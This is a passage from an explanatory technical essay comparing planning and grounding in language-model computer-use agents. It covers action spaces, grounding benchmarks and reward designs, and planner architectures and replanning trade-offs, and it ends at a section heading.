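# Planning and grounding in language-model agents, and which is harder to fine-tune

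## The levels of decision between a user's goal and a click

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates software for a user. The user types a request in ordinary words, and the model works through web pages, menus and forms until it finishes the task or gives up. It has to plan, which means working out what steps the request calls for, and it has to find the exact button or text box that each step needs, which researchers call grounding. Developers usually start from a general-purpose model and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of data from the task at hand.

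Researchers disagree about whether planning or grounding holds agents back, and about which is harder to improve by fine-tuning. They disagree partly about the evidence, and partly because there is another decision between making a plan and choosing a button, which some groups count as planning and others as grounding.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its developer documentation for connecting Claude models to a desktop, describes a loop between the model and an ordinary program that the developer runs. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more actions, such as a left click at a pair of coordinates. The program performs them in order on a real or virtual machine and returns the results, usually with a new screenshot. This repeats until the model answers in plain text without requesting an action,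 or the program reaches a cap on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's *Computer use* document essentially the same loop, except that Google's Gemini 3.x models also return a stated reason with each action. The record of observations and actions from one attempt is called a trajectory.

The model observes a page mainly as a screenshot or as text. The text is either the DOM (Document Object Model, the browser's internal tree of every element on a page) or the accessibility tree, a trimmed version that browsers build for screen readers. Raw page code is long. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a page with 423 elements whose code would take 186,490 tokens (the units in which a model reads its input), compared with 1,445 for the screenshot. Reading the accessibility tree often takes fewer tokens than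 a screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, and each element comes with a tag such as "ref_2" that the model can name to click it. The tree is of little use for maps, remote desktops and anything else that a page draws as a picture, so the model has to use coordinates for those.

An agent's action space is the set of things it may output. Anthropic's desktop tool has 17 actions. Thirteen of them work the mouse or keyboard (clicks, drags, scrolling, typing, key presses), and the other four take a screenshot, zoom in, report the cursor position or wait. These few actions allow many different outputs because they take arguments. On a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels, a click can land in 921,600 places, and the typing action accepts any text. Designers can shrink the action space. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents with three action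 spaces. The broadest included a web search and a jump to any address. A narrower one allowed only clicking, typing, selecting and hovering, and the model wrote out the target element. In the third, the program listed every valid action on the current page and the model replied with a number from the list.

### One task, three decisions

*PLAN-AND-ACT* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a small task that shows the levels well: "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project." GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and each project has a page that ranks its contributors.

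The agent first decides on subgoals, the intermediate results it needs on the way to the user's goal. Here the plan has two, neither of which specifies a click: navigate to the contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them.

Once the agent has its first subgoal, it must decide what to do next, a step called next-action choice. Clicking the "Contributors" link is the obvious action, though GitHub also offers a route through the "Insights" tab. If the link is below the visible part of the page, the agent should scroll.

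Finally, the agent has to locate the link. In the format that Erdogan and colleagues use, the output looks like `do(action="Click", element="15")`, where 15 is the number of an element in the page's code. An agent working from screenshots would output a pair of pixel coordinates instead. The word "Contributors" may well appear twice on the page, as the link and as a heading in the project's description, and clicking the heading does nothing.

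The agent cannot know who the top contributor is until after the click. In Erdogan and colleagues' system, the planner (the model that writes the subgoals) rewrites the remaining plan after every action, so it can now add the name. The executor, the model that turns subgoals into actions, then follows the new plan.

### The same split in symbols

Let $g$ be the user's goal, $h$ the history so far (including the current screen), $z$ a subgoal and $a$ an action. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ is then

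$$P(a \mid g,h)=\sum_{z} P_{\text{plan}}(z \mid g,h)\;P_{\text{exec}}(a \mid z,h)$$

The probability of an action is the sum, over every subgoal the agent might adopt, of the chance of adopting that subgoal times the chance that it leads to the action. Suppose the planner picks "open the contributors page" with probability 0.8 and "search for the project's owner" with probability 0.2, and the executor clicks the "Contributors" link 90% of the time under the first subgoal and 5% under the second. The click then has probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. A planner that always picks the right subgoal, paired with an executor that clicks the link 73% of the time, would give the same probability, so a success rate alone doesn't show whether the planner or the executor needs fixing.

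The formula assumes that the subgoal carries everything about the goal that the next action requires. Probability theory by itself gives the second factor as $P(a \mid z,g,h)$, but the formula drops $g$. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the planner writes its subgoals. Erdogan and colleagues instruct their planner to name New York as the arrival city in the relevant step, because "Input the arrival city" would not tell an executor which city to enter. They also show their executor the original request, so a vague plan does less damage in their system than the formula implies. *HiMe* (2026), a robot-control system, makes the stronger assumption that once the subgoal is fixed, the best action does not depend on the long-term history either. That seems reasonable for a robot arm reaching for a cup, but less safe for an agent that must collect twelve monthly order counts from a table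 too long for one screen. In that example, which comes from Erdogan and colleagues, the planner copies the counts found so far into each new plan.

The executor's factor splits again. Write $d$ for a description of the intended action, such as "click the Contributors link". Then

$$P(a \mid g,h)=\sum_{z}\sum_{d} P(z \mid g,h)\;P(d \mid z,h)\;P(a \mid d,h)$$

and the three factors have rather different things to learn. The first needs to know what the software can do, in what order, and how to tell that a subgoal is finished or hopeless. The second needs the habits of interfaces: that a dialog box has to go before anything else will respond, that a date field wants a certain format. The last needs only to match a description to a place on the screen, and it can do that in complete ignorance of what the user wants. Zheng and colleagues built their agent around this last boundary. They define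 an action as an element, an operation and a value (this button, click, nothing to type). In their experience simple text parsing recovers the operation and the value from the description well enough, and the trouble lies in finding the element.

A single model can make the decisions at every level. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has one model write, at every turn, whether to keep or switch the current subgoal, then the subgoal itself, then the action. The sum above leaves out the keep-or-switch decision, which matters because a subgoal normally lasts for several actions.

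Many agents never write down a subgoal. *A Survey of WebAgents* (2025) separates explicit planning, where the agent first breaks up the task, from implicit planning, where it goes straight from the request and page to an action. *WebUncertainty* (2026) draws the same distinction. Peng and colleagues found that in successful runs by implicit planners, the actions still fell into stretches that each served one intermediate aim. The levels therefore seem to exist in the agent's behaviour even when $z$ is invisible, but then nobody can check a subgoal directly or correct it.

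### Who owns the middle decision

Suppose the agent has the right subgoal, "open the contributors page", but chooses the "Issues" tab and clicks it accurately. Zheng and colleagues would count this as a failure of planning, and so would Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024). *From Grounding to Planning* isolates grounding by giving the model an instruction that already names the element, so everything before the naming is planning by definition. Aghzal and colleagues would count the same click as a failure of execution.

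| Study | Planning | Execution or grounding | Next-action choice falls under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Describing the next action in words | Finding the described element | Planning |
| Shlomov and colleagues | Choosing each action and its element from the overall goal | Finding an element that the instruction names | Planning |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Writing and revising high-level steps | Choosing and locating each action | Execution |
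| Aghzal and colleagues | Listing subgoals, with replanning as a separate layer | Turning a subgoal into a series of actions | Execution |
| Peng and colleagues | Choosing subgoals and when to switch | Choosing the action under the current subgoal | Execution |

It is no great surprise, then, that Shlomov and colleagues name planning as the main bottleneck while Aghzal and colleagues name low-level execution.

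The boundary can also move within one system. Erdogan and colleagues have the executor choose the next action, but their planner rewrites the plan after every action. In their order-count example, the first step of one revised plan is to scroll down and extract the next counts, and the executor then outputs "Scroll Down". The planner has more or less chosen that action, so any gain from replanning should be attributed partly to the middle level.

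Developers face the same choice when they divide work between models. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026), written for models the company has since replaced, suggests that advanced workflows may benefit from a strong reasoning model for "planning and decision-making" and a cheaper one for "the mechanical clicking steps". This appears to give the middle decision to the planner.

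### Where the two levels came from

The idea is much older than language models. Aghzal and colleagues trace their layers to classical work on automated planning, including 1990s research on hierarchical task planning, in which a program breaks a task into subtasks until it reaches steps it can perform directly. In 1999, Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced a version for reinforcement learning called "options", which are courses of action that run over many steps and have their own rule for stopping. Peng and colleagues build on that framework, using free-text subgoals instead of a fixed set.

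Robotics had a physical reason to separate the levels, because motors need continuous commands and deliberation is slow. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task-level action, such as a skill or a waypoint, that a lower-level controller carries out over time. It dates the combination of language-model planners and robot skills to 2022. The vocabulary is not settled in robotics either. In the household robot system *HELP* (2025), a "Low Level Planner" turns each subtask into executable actions, so the middle decision is called planning even though it belongs to the lower level.

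The analogy with robots is limited because the lowest level of a robot's hierarchy is motor control, which has no counterpart on a computer. Once the operating system has the coordinates, it performs the click. Much of what computer-use researchers call low-level execution would count as task-level choice in a robot.

### Learning from examples and learning from attempts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the correct output $y$ for each input $x$. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise $-\sum \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. For a planner, $x$ might be the request and the opening page, and $y$ a written plan. For an executor, $x$ is the plan, the earlier actions and the current page, and $y$ is one action. The method is simple and stable, but it treats every departure from $y$ as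 a mistake. If the person who recorded the example used the "Contributors" link, training penalises a model for giving more probability to the "Insights" tab, even though that route also works. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in testing. Scores against recorded steps differed noticeably from results on live websites because a task often has several workable plans.

Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model make its own attempts and scores them. Peng and colleagues define the aim as maximising the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward after step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, can make later rewards count for less. Any route that succeeds earns the reward, which removes the penalty on unusual but valid plans. In long tasks, however, the reward often comes only at the end, after what may be tens of thousands of tokens, and the training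 method has to work out which decisions led to it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does this by comparing attempts at the same task or step. A change that helps one level of decision can also harm another. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that explicit deliberation can improve planning and make visual grounding worse.

### What "harder to fine-tune" can mean

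"Harder" has at least four senses, and a planner could be harder to fine-tune than an executor in one sense and easier in another. The simplest sense is how many examples it takes to raise task success by one percentage point, but even this depends on whether one counts training examples or recorded trajectories. Erdogan and colleagues found that a successful trajectory had eight steps on average, so each one gave about eight training examples for the executor and one for the planner. A planner that needed a quarter as many examples as the executor would still need twice as many trajectories.

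A decision can also be harder to fine-tune in the sense that more data stops helping sooner. Erdogan and colleagues fine-tuned a model without a planner on 1,113 examples, and its score on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, rose from 9.85% to 36.36%. Another 923 trajectories added 0.61 percentage points. They take this as a sign that plan quality may be the bottleneck. But a model without a planner makes all three decisions itself, so any of them could have caused the plateau.

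The third is transfer to unfamiliar software. Zheng and colleagues report that a fine-tuned model, FLAN-T5-XL, got 53.5% of steps right on new tasks at websites it had trained on, 41.1% on new websites and 38.9% on new kinds of website. This model, too, chose the action and the element together. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) comes closer to separating the levels, because its 15,283 recorded phone tasks include both an overall instruction and step-by-step instructions. Outside the training domain, performance improved much more slowly with extra data, and the outlook was worst for high-level tasks, where the model has to work out the steps.

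Finally, labels may be hard to get. A recording of someone using a website contains every click but no subgoals. The clicks supply the action and the element without extra labelling, though not always cleanly. Shlomov and colleagues automatically extracted step instructions from existing recordings and kept 777 of 1,000 after removing ambiguous and corrupted ones. For high-level plans, Aghzal and colleagues had a language model write them for 104 tasks from experts' notes on the essential stages, then corrected the faulty steps by hand. Erdogan and colleagues had a language model infer a plan that would explain the clicks, though the same clicks will usually fit more than one plan.

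## How models learn to find the right element on a screen

A grounder is a model that makes only the last of the three decisions. It receives a screenshot and a phrase such as "the search bar at the top of the page" and outputs a place to click. Most of the studies below count choosing the next action as planning and give the grounder a finished description of that action.

### Picking from a list or pointing at a pixel

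Zheng and colleagues' web agent narrowed each page to a short list of candidate elements and had the model pick one, which makes grounding a multiple-choice question. A random guess among 20 candidates is right 5% of the time, whereas a random click on a 1280-by-720-pixel screen hits an 80-by-24-pixel button about 0.2% of the time.

The list normally has to come from the page's code or accessibility tree, though, and these have gaps. The agent can't pick an element that is missing from the list. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of a million home pages, 95.9% of which had accessibility errors such as images without a text description, with an average of 56.8 errors per page.

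UGround, a grounding model first released in 2024, works from the screenshot alone. Given a description of an element, it writes the element's pixel coordinates as ordinary text, for example "(556, 26)". Small labels are legible only at high resolution, but UGround's image encoder takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The system therefore cuts each screenshot into up to 36 tiles, enough for a screen of 1344 by 1344.

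### What the tests measure

Researchers usually test grounders on single screenshots. In several common tests, an answer is correct if the predicted point falls inside the box that marks the target (*GUI-Lens*, 2026). ScreenSpot, one of the most widely used tests, has 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web interfaces. ScreenSpot-v2 has the same number of instructions, with corrected labels (*Learning from Reliable Negatives*, 2026).

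*ScreenSpot-Pro*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, presents a harder benchmark of the same name. It has 1,581 examples from 23 applications, and the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* lists Photoshop, Android Studio and the chip-design program Quartus II among them. Professional programs fill high-resolution displays with small controls, so each target takes up a smaller share of the picture.

Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, regard such resolutions as unnatural. They built their own test, OSWorld-G, from ordinary-sized screenshots that earlier models had produced while working on desktop tasks. It has 564 examples, which took about half an hour each to annotate. Some instructions only require matching the text of a label. Others require recognising an icon, telling apart similar buttons in different panels, or placing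 the cursor precisely, such as between two particular characters. In 54 examples the element isn't on the screen, and the right answer is to refuse.

OSWorld-G also shows that grounding is hard to separate from knowledge of software. To follow the instruction "Open the filter function for search settings," a model has to know that a funnel icon means "filter". Xie and colleagues rewrote every instruction so that it needed no such knowledge, and this one became a request to click the button with a funnel on the right of the search settings bar. Accuracy generally rose. In the scores that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled in *GTA1*, OpenAI's Operator agent went from 40.6% to 57.8%, and the larger of Xie and colleagues' own models from 54.1% to 63.8%. So about 10 to 17 points of these two models' apparent grounding error came from missing knowledge about software, which a planner could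 supply by writing better descriptions.

Gou and colleagues saw a similar effect on ScreenSpot, whose original instructions are often as short as "close". When GPT-4o rewrote them as fuller descriptions, UGround's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 81.4%. But the accuracy of a version of UGround built on a newer base model fell from 86.3% to 84.0%, presumably because the newer model could already interpret the short instructions and some of GPT-4o's descriptions were wrong.

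### Making training pairs in bulk

Each training example for a grounder has a screenshot and a phrase as input and a location as output. Web pages are an easy source of examples because the browser has the picture and the code that produced it, and the code gives every element's exact bounding box. Only the phrase takes much work to produce. People may describe how an element looks ("hollow heart button"), where it is ("button below the Pokémon shirt") or what it does, and Gou and colleagues wanted their data to include all three kinds of description.

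Their pipeline starts from text that developers wrote in a page's code, such as the label for screen readers. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, a model that reads images, receives this text with a picture of the element and writes further descriptions, which a smaller language model shortens. Hand-written rules add phrases about position. This produced 9 million elements on 773,000 screenshots. Existing Android datasets and some descriptions written by GPT models brought the total to 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots.

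UGround scored 73.3% on ScreenSpot, compared with 53.4% for an earlier grounder, SeeClick, and 18.3% for GPT-4o. None of its grounding data came from desktop software, yet it found 63.6% of the desktop icons and widgets, while SeeClick found 30.0%. Much of what a grounder learns from web pages evidently carries over to other interfaces. The base model also mattered, since a version of UGround with a different base model scored 86.3% at about the same size and with the same data mixture.

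Web pages have few examples of common desktop actions, such as clicking a spreadsheet cell or resizing a text box. Xie and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with Jedi, a dataset of 4 million synthetic examples. They collected icons from open-source projects and websites, and extracted more from the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu software. For interactive components such as sliders and menus, they took example code from interface libraries and had a language model adapt it to a particular use, such as a slider for an air conditioner. They then rendered the code and extracted each element's coordinates. Whole-screen layouts came from design templates, which record every element's bounding box, and from screenshots of real applications. GPT-4o and Claude described how the elements looked and what they did.

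They used the data to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text. Its accuracy rose from 31.4% to 54.1% on OSWorld-G, from 27.6% to 39.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and from 88.8% to 91.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, where there was less room for improvement. Xie and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the data, for the same number of steps, and saw no sign that the gains were leveling off. Erdogan and colleagues did hit a plateau, with a model that also chose its actions.

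By late 2026, developers no longer needed real interface code. In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), an image generator draws the screens that a model practises on. Training on these screens raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 31.7% to 57.1%. The starting figure looks very low, because *BiGrounder* (2026) reports 64.5% for the same base model with no extra training, more than the *AutoGUIWorld* model scored after training. Different prompts and image settings probably explain the gap, and part of the gain from training may come from the model adapting to one test set-up.

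Automatic labels also contain mistakes. An animation or a loading delay can leave the recorded box misaligned with the screenshot. Yang and colleagues run a separate detector over each screenshot and discard the example if the recorded box doesn't overlap well enough with anything detected. Xie and colleagues cleaned some older datasets by keeping only the examples where the prediction of an existing grounder, UI-TARS-72B, matched the label. This filter removes bad labels, but it presumably also removes hard, correctly labeled examples that the grounder got wrong.

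### Training on the centre, or on any click that lands

Early grounders mostly learned by supervised fine-tuning, with the centre of the target as the correct answer. If the search bar is centred on (556, 26), training raises the probability of exactly those digits. A click at (540, 30) would also select the search bar, but training counts it as wrong and doesn't directly account for how close it is.

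Yang and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes grounders less robust, and that it helps explain why they do badly on complex, high-resolution screens. They trained their own grounder, GTA1, by reinforcement learning instead. The model proposes several points for the same screenshot and description, and each point $(x, y)$ earns the reward

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_{\min}\le x\le x_{\max}\ \text{and}\ y_{\min}\le y\le y_{\max}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

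where the limits are the edges of the target's box. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the point did than the others in its group:

$$A_n=\frac{r_n-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The first version of *GTA1* (2025) gives a group size of eight. Suppose two of the eight points land in the box. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. Training makes the hits more likely, no matter where in the box they fell. If all eight points miss, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the example.

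GTA1's 7-billion-parameter version started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Further training raised its accuracy from 42.0% to 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, from 89.7% to 92.4% on ScreenSpot-v2, and from 64.2% to 67.7% on OSWorld-G with the rewritten instructions. These gains are worthwhile, but Yang and colleagues don't compare them with the gains from supervised fine-tuning of the same model on the same cleaned data, so some of the eight points on ScreenSpot-Pro may come from the extra data and not from the reward.

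Their comparison of different rewards is better controlled. Some earlier grounders also had to predict the target's whole box, or to write out some reasoning before answering. Yang and colleagues tried adding rewards for both:

| Reward | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G, rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click only | 50.1% | 92.4% | 67.7% |
| Click and written reasoning | 46.9% | 93.2% | 67.0% |
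| Click and box | 42.2% | 89.2% | 59.2% |
| Click, box and written reasoning | 44.5% | 89.3% | 59.9% |

Asking for the box clearly hurts performance. The effect of reasoning is smaller and depends on the test. On AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks, Yang and colleagues found that a model that also received the goal and its earlier actions completed 44% of tasks with reasoning and 39% without. Its grounding accuracy on recorded phone tasks was about the same either way. Reasoning may help a model choose an action more than it helps it find an element.

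A yes-or-no reward has a weakness of its own. Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, point out that a click on the very edge of a button earns as much as one in the middle, so the model may learn where elements end and not where their centres are. They use a continuous reward instead:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+e^{-4d^2} & \text{inside the box}\\ 0 & \text{outside}\end{cases}$$

$d$ is the larger of two ratios, the click's horizontal distance from the centre divided by half the box's width and its vertical distance divided by half the box's height. The reward is 2 at the centre, about 1.37 halfway to an edge and about 1.02 at the edge. This brings back the preference for the centre, but a click elsewhere in the box still gets at least half of the maximum reward, whereas supervised training counts it as an error.

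When every attempt misses, Lian and colleagues crop the screenshot to 60% of its width and height, keeping the target inside, and let the model try again, up to four attempts in all. They estimate that without this, at least 19% of the examples would have taught the model nothing in the first pass through the data. They report that the continuous reward improved ScreenSpot-Pro results by about 10% and the cropping by 12.4%. These figures appear to be relative, because elsewhere they describe a rise from 39.5% to 48.7% as 23%. If so, each technique added about three or four percentage points.

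UI-AGILE and GTA1 start from different base models, so their scores don't show which has the better reward. UI-AGILE-7B and Jedi-7B share a base model, but UI-AGILE used far less data. It reached 44.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro after two passes over about 9,000 examples, while Jedi reached 39.5% with 4 million. On ScreenSpot-v2, they scored 92.1% and 91.7%. The examples were different, and reinforcement learning uses each one several times, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It does suggest that a base model that already reads screens fairly well can learn to click more accurately from a few thousand good examples.

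Changing the model's output also avoids treating the centre of an element as the only correct answer. *Seg2Click* (2026) describes a model that marks all the pixels where a click would work. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, it scored 47.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 4.8 points above GUI-Actor, an earlier grounding model with the same base.

### Scores in late 2026

General-purpose models used to be very bad at finding the right element on a screen. GPT-4o scored 0.8% on the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 92.7% without tools, compared with 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports nearly the same score for GPT-6 Astra, 93.2%.

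| Test | Earlier grounder | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | SeeClick, 53.4% | Seg2Click-9B, 92.1% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | SeeClick, 55.1% | GroundAnything, 95.6% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | SeeClick, 1.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 92.7% |
| OSWorld-G | OS-Atlas-7B, 27.7% | GroundAnything, 81.2% |

OSWorld-G scores are not always comparable across papers, because some use the original instructions and others use the easier rewritten ones. A correct click is also only one step of a task, so none of these numbers measures how often an agent finishes its work. Most of the tests use clean screenshots, but *GlassGround* (2026) lists newer tests that move the target, cover part of a window or rephrase the instruction.

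Smaller models have also improved, but how much they still gain from fine-tuning varies. *BiGrounder* gave Qwen3.5-9B supervised training on 100,000 examples and reinforcement learning on another 10,000, but its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose only from 65.2% to 65.7%. GroundAnything scored 76.0%, compared with 65.3% for its base model.

Part of the remaining error on dense screens comes from the size of the image the model has to search. Lian and colleagues cropped each ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot to 1024 by 1024 pixels around the target, which raised the accuracy of UGround's 7-billion-parameter version from 31.6% to 56.0% with no new training. A real agent doesn't know where to crop, so their practical version splits the screen into four overlapping parts, gets one candidate from each, and has a second model choose the candidate that fits the description. This raised UI-AGILE-7B's accuracy from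 44.0% to 48.7%. At least one of the four candidates was right 59.2% of the time, so wrong choices by the second model lowered accuracy by about ten points.

Later methods are better at choosing where to zoom. *MHVF* (2026) collects reported ScreenSpot-Pro scores, including 80.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model with zooming and 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with *GUI-Lens*'s step-by-step cropping.

### Where grounding still fails

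Icons without text are the most persistent problem. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the smaller GTA1 model missed 34.5% of text targets and 74.8% of icons. The 32-billion-parameter version missed 21.1% of text targets and 61.1% of icons, and the *AutoGUIWorld* model, from October 2026, missed 28.0% and 67.1%. A text target often shares words with the instruction, but to find an icon the model must have learned what the symbol means, and professional software may use symbols that few web pages do.

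Icons in computer-aided design (CAD) programs are especially hard to find. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), Qwen3-VL missed 85.9% of CAD icons when it looked at the screen once, and 59.4% when it could inspect promising regions more closely. In office software, closer inspection cut the error from 64.2% to 32.1%. GroundAnything does better, with errors of 28.1% on CAD icons and 18.2% on icons in scientific software. GPT-6 Astra's overall error of about 7% leaves little room for failure rates this high, so icons may no longer be a serious obstacle for the strongest models.

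Setting a control to an exact value is harder than clicking it. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,209 examples on desktop, web and phone screens. A typical instruction is to move a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%. The model points first to the control and then to the place that would produce the new setting. In this example, the second target is about 2% of the screen's width. The instruction names both the control and its final state, so there is nothing left to plan. Ji and colleagues count working out the position as grounding.

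The best of the eight models they tested, UGround-7B, found the control 53.0% of the time but reached the exact state only 22.8% of the time, an error rate of 77.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 90.0% of the time and GPT-4o 95.7%. The type of control made an enormous difference:

| Control | UGround: finds the control | UGround: hits the right spot | Gemini 2.5 Flash: finds the control | Gemini 2.5 Flash: hits the right spot |
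|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 82.1% | 0.0% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| Plus and minus buttons | 96.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Radio buttons | 67.6% | 61.8% | 91.2% | 67.6% |
| Expandable section | 95.7% | 4.3% | 52.2% | 4.3% |

Plus and minus buttons are separate targets, much like those in ordinary grounding data. A slider has no visible element at "77.7%", so the model has to work out a position along the track.

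Ji and colleagues tested whether models had trouble understanding the instruction or locating the target. A written description of the target hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's results. On phone screens, it reached the exact state 17.6% of the time without the description and 17.9% with it. A suggested box around the target raised the rate to 26.1%, and the box and description together raised it to 29.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had produced these hints itself in separate calls, so it could evidently locate some targets that it missed when it had to answer in a single call.

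The headline error rate may exaggerate how often agents fail in real use. Every model scores exactly zero on seven types of control, including date pickers and dropdown lists, even for finding the control. Ji and colleagues take the near-zero results on dates, colours and similar choices as a real weakness, but missing data seems more likely, because several of the same models find most of the other controls. The test also allows only one attempt on a static screenshot, whereas an agent in use can look at where the slider ended up and adjust it, or type the number if the program has a box for it. All eight models are also well behind those of late 2026.

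Grounders are also bad at refusing when the target isn't on the screen. Xie and colleagues made more than 2.6 million refusal examples by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots, yet Jedi-7B correctly refused only 4 of the 54 impossible requests in OSWorld-G (7.4%). Most of the other models they tested never refused correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 38.9% of the time. GTA1 scored zero. Its reward gives credit only for a click inside a box, so that stage of training never rewards a refusal. If a planner's instruction names a Firefox icon that isn't on the screen, these grounders will usually click something else.

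## How models break a goal into subtasks

The quality of a grounder's instructions limits how well it can perform. In a modular agent, a planner writes those instructions or the subgoals they are based on. The planner is usually a general-purpose language model with a long prompt and no extra training for planning. In most of the studies below, planning means writing and revising subgoals, while the executor chooses each action.

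### What a planner reads and writes

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts for a simple planner. The model gets the user's goal and one screenshot of the opening page, and must write a numbered list of subtasks that leads all the way to the goal. The list can't include mouse clicks, optional steps or steps that only check earlier ones. In the prompt's example, the user asks to book the cheapest round trip from New York to San Francisco next weekend. The example plan has seven steps, from opening a flight-booking site to completing the purchase, and none is much more detailed than "Sort results by price".

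The executor chooses each action from a prompt that contains the plan, as text, and the current page. It has to work out which step of the plan it has reached, and it may ignore the plan altogether. Too much detail in the plan can also cause failures. On some easy tasks, Zambrano and colleagues' executors failed because they were looking for the exact words or page sections in the plan, when a looser reading would have been enough.

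Some planners use a more complex structure than a list. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a supervisor model to draw up a graph of subtasks, with an arrow wherever one subtask needs the result of another. For a holiday, searching for flights and searching for attractions are independent, so no arrow joins them. A planner then writes intermediate objectives for one subtask at a time, and an executor turns those into actions. Both receive only the current subtask, the actions taken so far within it and the results of the subtasks it depends on. This keeps the prompts short and keeps a mistake in the flight search out of the prompts for the attraction search.

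### Fixed plans and revised plans

The simplest planner runs once, before the first action. In the GitHub task from earlier, its plan can't include the top contributor's name, so the executor has to read the ranking and decide whom to follow, which was supposed to be the planner's job. Running the planner again after the click on "Contributors" lets it make that decision.

Erdogan and colleagues found that with fixed plans, their executor did well at opening a particular page or sorting a table, but struggled when the right step depended on a page's contents. An empty search result causes a similar problem, because the executor may carry on with steps that assume there were results. Their planner therefore revises the plan after every action, using the current page and the earlier plans and actions. Training the planner to do this raised the success rate about ten percentage points above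 their best result with fixed plans.

They also acknowledge that a planner call after every action is slow. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, write the trade-off as a comparison of benefit and cost. Let $c$ be what the agent currently knows, $p_{\text{old}}$ its existing plan, $p_{\text{new}}$ the plan it would write now, and $V(c,p)$ the reward it can expect from here on if it follows plan $p$. Replanning is worthwhile when

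$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(c,p_{\text{new}})-V(c,p_{\text{old}})\right] > C_{\text{tokens}}+C_{\text{latency}}+C_{\text{noise}}$$

Replanning at every step makes the model generate more text, which takes time. It can also do harm by changing course too often, since an imperfect planner may drop one subgoal for another and then switch back. In the GitHub task, a new plan is very useful just after the contributors page opens, because the page supplies the missing name. After a routine scroll, the new plan will probably just reword the old one, and rewriting it could introduce a mistake.

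Paglieri and colleagues tested how often a model should plan. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, to plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never. The model played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and searched a network of paths that it could see only a little at a time. An intermediate frequency worked best in both. Planning at every step used more computation and led to more backtracking. Neither task involved navigating a computer screen, so the best interval for a web agent could be quite different.

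Li and colleagues' planner limits the damage in another way, by rewriting only the plan for the current subtask when something unexpected happens. They compared it with a prompted version of Erdogan and colleagues' design, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both. Their planner scored 73% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, while the other scored 57%. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, the average rewards were 56.2 and 45.4. Their method also used up to 82% fewer tokens. But an agent that reasoned and acted one step at a time, without a separate plan, scored 72% and 58.3, so their planner's advantage over the other came mostly from hurting performance less. These tasks don't involve operating a screen either.

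A fixed plan can go further and list every action in advance, so that choosing each action becomes part of planning. If a page then differs from the page the agent planned for, the agent must replan or fail. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, built a full-plan agent because they knew of no web agent that worked strictly this way. They compared it with a step-by-step agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a map and a copy of GitLab. The step-by-step agent stayed closer to the routes people took and completed 38.41% of tasks. The full-plan agent did better on technical measures such as element accuracy, where it scored 89%.

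### Lists, checklists, pseudocode and prose

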